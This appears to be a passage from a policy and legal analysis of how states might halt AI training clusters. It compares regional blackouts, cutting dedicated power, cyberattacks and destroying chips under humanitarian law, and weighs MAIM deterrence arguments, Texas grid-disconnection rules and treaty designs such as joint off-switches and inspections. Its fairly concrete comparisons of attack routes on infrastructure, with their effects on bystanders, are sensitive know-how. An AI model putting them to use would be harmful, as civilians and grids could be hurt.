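Some duties apply even to operations that do not legally count as attacks. Warring states must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The rule protecting drinking water also forbids rendering water systems useless, which a hacker can do without damaging them.

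It is also unsettled whether attackers must count the loss under proportionality when an attack on a military target leaves civilian systems intact but not working. The ICRC's broader approach makes more sense for electricity, because an undamaged power station is no use to people if it supplies no power.

### A shared plant, a dedicated plant and the cluster

In a war, a power station that feeds both an AI cluster and a city may be easier to classify as a military objective than the cluster itself. A city's grid often supplies a base, a port or an arms factory, while a cluster that trains commercial models may have no military users. The Hirgigo majority also thought that power stations usually qualify as military objectives.

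But that doesn't give the attacker a legal reason to stop the cluster. If the station is a target because it supplies a naval base, the advantage to weigh is the harm to the base, and stopping a civilian cluster doesn't add to that advantage.

If the cluster does work for the armed forces, the Hirgigo reasoning about Massawa applies. Equipment that powers a military objective also contributes to military action, so the station becomes a possible target. Attacking the station is still harder to justify than attacking the cluster, because it would cause more civilian harm for less military advantage. The city would lose electricity at once, while a cluster with enough diesel could keep running for a day or two. If the attacker could hit the cluster instead and endanger fewer civilians, the rule on choosing between targets would require it to do so.

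The table compares physical attacks on four kinds of target.

| Target | Military objective? | Main civilian harm to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Plant that feeds a city and the cluster | Often, because of its other military customers | Deaths and illness from the blackout, as far ahead as the attacker must look |
| Plant that feeds only the cluster | Only if the cluster is one | Workers and neighbors |
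| Cluster that only trains models | Only with a present or intended military use | Workers and neighbors |
| Cluster that also serves the public | Only with a present or intended military use | The same, plus any injury or death from lost services |

A dedicated plant removes most of the difference between attacking the power supply and attacking the computers. If the cluster is civilian, the plant falls within the Hirgigo exception for stations that are separate from the grid and cannot affect the war, and the attacker may not lawfully hit either. If the cluster is a military objective, the plant probably is too, and destroying it cuts off nobody else's electricity.

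In that case the plant might even be the better target, because wrecking its transformers could stop the chips without endangering the people who work in the data center. If the cluster also ran hospital software, the attacker would have to take into account the effects of losing that software, whether the attack hit the plant or the computers.

Additional Protocol I gives nuclear plants special protection even when they are military objectives, because an attack could release radiation. Dunlap suggested that an attack on Iran's only working nuclear plant spare the reactor and hit the transformers or power lines outside it. An attacker could do the same to a reactor that supplied only an AI cluster, but would have to be sure the reactor could shut down safely without that equipment.

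## The two routes compared as ways to enforce a limit on AI

A state that wants to stop a cluster because its owner has broken an agreed limit can cut the power or disable the cluster directly. The table splits each route in two because the effects of a power cut depend mainly on how many other customers share the supply, and those of a direct attack mainly on whether it destroys anything.

| | Regional blackout | Cut to the cluster's own line or plant | Cyberattack on the cluster | Destroying its chips or cooling |
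|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of stopping the work | Low if the site has diesel or its own plant | Good, unless the site has another source of power | Unknown; may reach only some machines | High at that site |
| Length of the halt | Usually hours; months only under repeated bombardment | Hours if breakers open; weeks or more if equipment breaks | Probably hours or days if checkpoints survive | Weeks or months, until new equipment arrives |
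| Harm to bystanders | Severe if it lasts | Small, unless the public relies on the cluster | Small, with the same exception | Staff, with the same exception |
| Reversibility | Good for machines, not for people who came to harm | Good if nothing breaks | Good if nothing breaks | Poor |
| Ability to repeat | Poor for hackers, better for an air force | The same | Poor once the owner finds the way in | Realistic only in open war |

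### Stopping the machines and keeping them stopped

The main reason to expect the direct route to work more reliably is that generators and on-site power plants can keep a cluster running through a power cut, but not if its own computers have failed.

Whether hackers could stop a whole cluster is still an open question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI program (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, draws a comparison with Stuxnet, malware that probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis expects widespread damage to AI hardware to be at least as hard to achieve, because different organizations run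 different machines. Staff who noticed the attack could also save the remaining machines by turning off their power.

The comparison suits an attacker who wants to destroy chips, but it understates how easily one could pause a training run. Training would also stop if staff turned off the cluster to protect it. An attack that reached a tenth of the chips might also interrupt a run in which all the chips work in lockstep, though the developer could remove the faulty machines and continue with the rest.

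The attacker also has to know whether the work has stopped. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to watch each other's AI progress than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Cutting the power may make a halt easier to confirm, because a satellite could probably detect the drop in heat when a site's chips and cooling are off. A site with disrupted software may look much the same from outside as one that is working.

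After a power cut, the owner still has the chips, which are the hardest part to replace. It can bring generators to them, as xAI did near Memphis, or move them to a building that has electricity. The owner of a bombed cluster has to buy new chips, and other states can interfere with the purchase. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years. Destroying the chips and then blocking replacements probably has the best chance of keeping a single site idle for the six months that Delaney requires, but it would also probably count as a use of force.

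If an attack by either route damages no equipment, it can be reversed, but usually the victim can reverse it too. A state that wants to restore power in exchange for compliance needs to keep the power off until the rival agrees. In Ukraine, utility crews ended the blackouts within hours, and a developer's engineers would likewise try to restart a disabled cluster. Even the officials who said American hackers could restore power in Caracas at will did not say the hackers could stop the Venezuelans from restoring it first.

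Hacking is hard to repeat by either route because the target can respond in ways that make a second attack harder. A utility can switch its substations to manual control, and a developer can disconnect its training cluster from outside networks while it looks for the intruders. Both responses are expensive and slow down normal work, so the attacker still achieves some disruption.

### Counting the bystanders

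Take a cluster that draws 600 megawatts in a region that uses 6,000 megawatts in total, including the cluster. A blackout of the whole region cuts off nine megawatts of other demand for each megawatt of compute:

(6,000 − 600) / 600 = 9

The other 5,400 megawatts would supply roughly 4 to 5.4 million American homes. This scales up a figure from a Modern War Institute article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, two professors at the US Naval War College, who write that 20 megawatts would supply 15,000 to 20,000 homes. In a real region, factories, shops and hospitals would use much of that power, so fewer homes would go dark, but people would also lose jobs and services.

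The ratio gets worse if the cluster has backup power. With two days of diesel, a four-day blackout would stop the chips only for the last two days. Other customers would lose 518,400 megawatt-hours and the chips 28,800, a ratio of 18 to one. If an on-site plant could power the whole cluster, the blackout would stop no computing at all.

A blackout cuts off less other demand per megawatt of compute when the cluster is larger. If the cluster drew 2,000 of the region's 6,000 megawatts, the blackout would cut off two megawatts of other demand for each megawatt of compute. But a rival with a 600-megawatt cluster in each of ten such regions could keep working until the attacker had blacked out all ten, which would cut off 54,000 megawatts of other demand.

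Cutting a line or plant that serves only the cluster brings the ratio close to zero, though it may not reach zero because suddenly losing a large load can briefly disturb the rest of the grid. Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, reports that state regulators approved rules in July meant to prevent cascading outages, though Virginia's grid withstood a much larger loss that month.

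The 2016 attack north of Kyiv cut off about 203 megawatts of load, nearly all of which served the public. That is a third of what the cluster in the example draws, and about a seventh of the 1,400 megawatts of computing equipment at OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas. Cutting a dedicated line to a large AI site could remove several times as much load without causing a public blackout.

Megawatts are a poor measure of the harm from a direct attack, because the harm depends on who uses the computers, and those users may be in several countries.

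### Whether sabotage can deny progress or only delay it

A state can deter a rival by denial, which means convincing it that its project will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the harm it suffers will outweigh the gains even if the project succeeds. Abecassis treats the threat to sabotage AI projects as denial and doubts that it would work. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a version from before the attack. He concludes that a delay is too small a setback to deter a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance.

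He expects MAIM would then have to rely on broader punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. A regional blackout is already close to such punishment. In the example, nine-tenths of the lost electricity would have supplied people and businesses outside the project, so the victim could reasonably see the blackout as an attack on its population.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both slowed down but kept going. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results depend on how much damage the organizers and players think sabotage would do.

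In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also from April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. They also think the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

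In their reply that September, Hendrycks and Khoja say they want MAIM to prevent destabilizing projects for some years, until states can adopt an arrangement they can verify. They quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues, who argue that halting an AI program would leave a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat would give the state little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to pay for protection, and that its rivals would learn it was hostile if it kept hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate.

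The evidence from power grids supports Abecassis's view of how much a single attack can achieve. One outage delays work for little more than the length of the outage plus the time to restart. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the cost of protection is reasonable, but it is weaker for electricity than for other kinds of sabotage. Developers are already building their own power plants and spreading training across sites for other reasons, so a threat to the grid would add little to their costs.

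The usefulness of an attack also depends on how long an "intelligence recursion" lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Abecassis notes that others think it could outpace any response. In a slow recursion, the attacker would have to keep the clusters off for a long time or strike repeatedly. A week's pause might be more useful in a fast one, but the attacker would need to have gained access to the network before the recursion began.

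No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, which Hendrycks and Khoja take as a sign that the threat of retaliation already protects it. Data centers may get similar protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, recommends that the US government commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, to attacks on AI infrastructure. If it did, attackers would have less reason to expect a milder response to disabling a data center than to disabling a grid.

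Delaney later reviewed the arguments on both sides. He gives two examples of sabotage that could do more than delay a project for a few days:

- China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then not trust the model with military work. A power cut could not have this effect, because it leaves the model as it was at the last checkpoint.
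- A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damaged both the grid and electronic equipment, including data centers. Delaney thinks this could set AI back by years. It would combine the power route with the direct route, but at the cost of starting a nuclear war and cutting off electricity across much of a continent.

Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, would rather make AI harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient without trying to restrict the pace of progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would include protection from blackouts, which would make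 cutting the power even less useful for a state trying to enforce a limit.

### Building data centers far from cities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose building data centers in remote places, a policy they call "city avoidance". Delaney lists a similar policy for governments that favor MAIM, but adds that the sites should be separate from critical civilian and military infrastructure. This matters for the power supply because a data center in a desert may still share transmission lines with a city.

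Vogt and Kollars report that companies already plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. One proposed campus in Utah would cover 40,000 acres and have its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station.

Sites like this one would be nearly immune to a regional blackout. A remote area may have too few transmission lines for a cluster that needs gigawatts, which gives the developer another reason to generate its own electricity. Avoiding cities could therefore protect clusters from attacks on the public grid. This would be good for the public, but the attacker would have to target the cluster or its power plant directly.

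An attack on a dedicated power station in the desert would harm almost no bystanders beyond its workers, which makes it easier to defend legally and perhaps more tempting. Cutting power that data centers share with a city would also harm civilians. MAIM's supporters therefore want data centers to have separate power, but a government that wanted its AI projects to survive might prefer them to share. Deliberately using civilians to discourage attacks would be indefensible, but a government could get the same effect by connecting data centers wherever the grid had room.

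Remote sites protect people from explosions and power cuts more than from the loss of computing, because a bank's customers may live a thousand miles from the servers that handle their payments. To reduce the harm from lost computing as well, a developer would have to train its models at sites that do not serve the public and give up the chance to earn money from idle chips.

### Disconnection by the host state

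A government that wants to stop a cluster on its own territory can order the utility to disconnect the site, so it does not need hackers. Some American utilities already have the equipment and the legal authority to cut off large customers in an emergency.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is the clearest example. It is aimed mainly at customers that use 75 megawatts or more on the ERCOT grid, which serves most of Texas. When electricity is so short that the grid operator has to start cutting customers off, utilities must be able to reduce the supply to large users that connected after 2025. Utilities must install any equipment this requires before connecting the customer. The law exempts certain critical industrial sites and gas facilities.

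Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that the Texas law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of residential customers without electricity while nearby industrial sites kept running. The law lets the grid operator cut power to a cluster to keep homes supplied, whereas a regional blackout meant to stop a cluster would cut power to homes as well.

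A separate rule covers large sites with backup generators that can carry at least half their demand. Before ERCOT starts cutting off other customers, it can tell the utility to make these sites switch to their generators or use less power. A data center that switches to its generators can keep computing. Either choice helps the grid, but an AI limit would require the chips to stop.

Texas regulators went further in July 2026 with two AI data centers that share a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm White & Case, explains that both sites, which together account for 525.5 megawatts, must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. The developers argued that the requirement should cover no more than the wind farm's output, but the regulators disagreed.

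Crusoe, one of the companies involved, also argued that shutting down in 30 minutes causes hardware failures and can lose data. It had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the concern that some machines will not restart after a power cut. The regulators treated the damage as a commercial risk that developers accept in exchange for a faster connection. Half an hour is at least enough time to save a checkpoint, which a sudden blackout does not allow.

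In principle, ordered disconnection does well on all five measures. It takes minutes instead of months of preparation, lasts as long as the order does, affects few other customers, and is easy to reverse or repeat. But ERCOT's powers depend on a shortage of electricity and don't allow it to disconnect a site because of what the site is computing. Texas would need another law for that.

An order that covers only the grid would also miss on-site generation. The wider wind-farm site is due to have 933 megawatts of gas turbines that are not connected to the grid. White & Case suggests the 30-minute rule might encourage developers to build more self-sufficient sites. A government that used grid connections to enforce an AI limit would give developers a stronger reason to do so.

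The state can also refuse to connect a new site. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a connection. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they fail to disclose their owners, finances and water use. ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The audit is unrelated to AI safety, but a government enforcing a limit on AI would need much of the same information.

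Commercial pressure can weaken such rules. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September Texas regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to meet deadlines. A country that feared losing an AI race would probably be even more reluctant to disconnect its best clusters.

### What an agreement between states would need

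Between rival states, disconnecting a data center from the grid works only if the host state agrees to carry it out. The host state's law would have to make a breach of the AI limit a ground for disconnection, and the states would have to agree on who decides whether a breach has occurred. Without a ruling on the breach, the utility would have to choose between following its own government and following a foreign one.

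The order would have to cover every source of electricity at the site, including generators, batteries and any private power plant. The Texas law already makes large customers tell their utility about backup generators, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT. Under an agreement, inspectors from the other side would need similar records and a way to check them.

Electricity meters could show that a site was off if they covered the on-site plant as well as the grid connection. They are less useful while the site is on, because total power use does not reveal whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An agreement that banned only some kinds of training would need inspections of the computing itself. Inspectors would also have to keep track of the chips, because the owner could move them to another building. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two tools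 that might help: devices that verify a chip's location and AI-assisted data center inspections.

Control of the switch would be the most sensitive issue. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise the possibility of a "joint off-switch", but few governments would let a rival turn off their largest AI clusters at will. The rival might misuse the switch in an unrelated crisis, and hackers would try to take it over. Alternatively, the host could disconnect the site by a fixed deadline while foreign inspectors watch, and both governments would have to approve before it is reconnected. The host would keep control of its own grid, and the other side would have some protection against an early restart.

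The agreement should also give customers time to move elsewhere. The Texas regulators want ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' notice when practicable, and a voluntary program under the same law gives large users at least 24 hours. A hospital that depends on an AI service may need longer. A day's warning would do little harm if the breach concerned a training run with months to go, but it might be too long if an intelligence recursion had already begun.

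It is unclear what would lead rivals to accept all this. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could push them toward inspections. Abecassis calls that circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, though they think either might risk it if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

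An agreement to disconnect would at least make defiance easier to recognize. If the host refused an order, inspectors could report that the site was still drawing power, and the other parties could impose sanctions before anyone considered sabotage.
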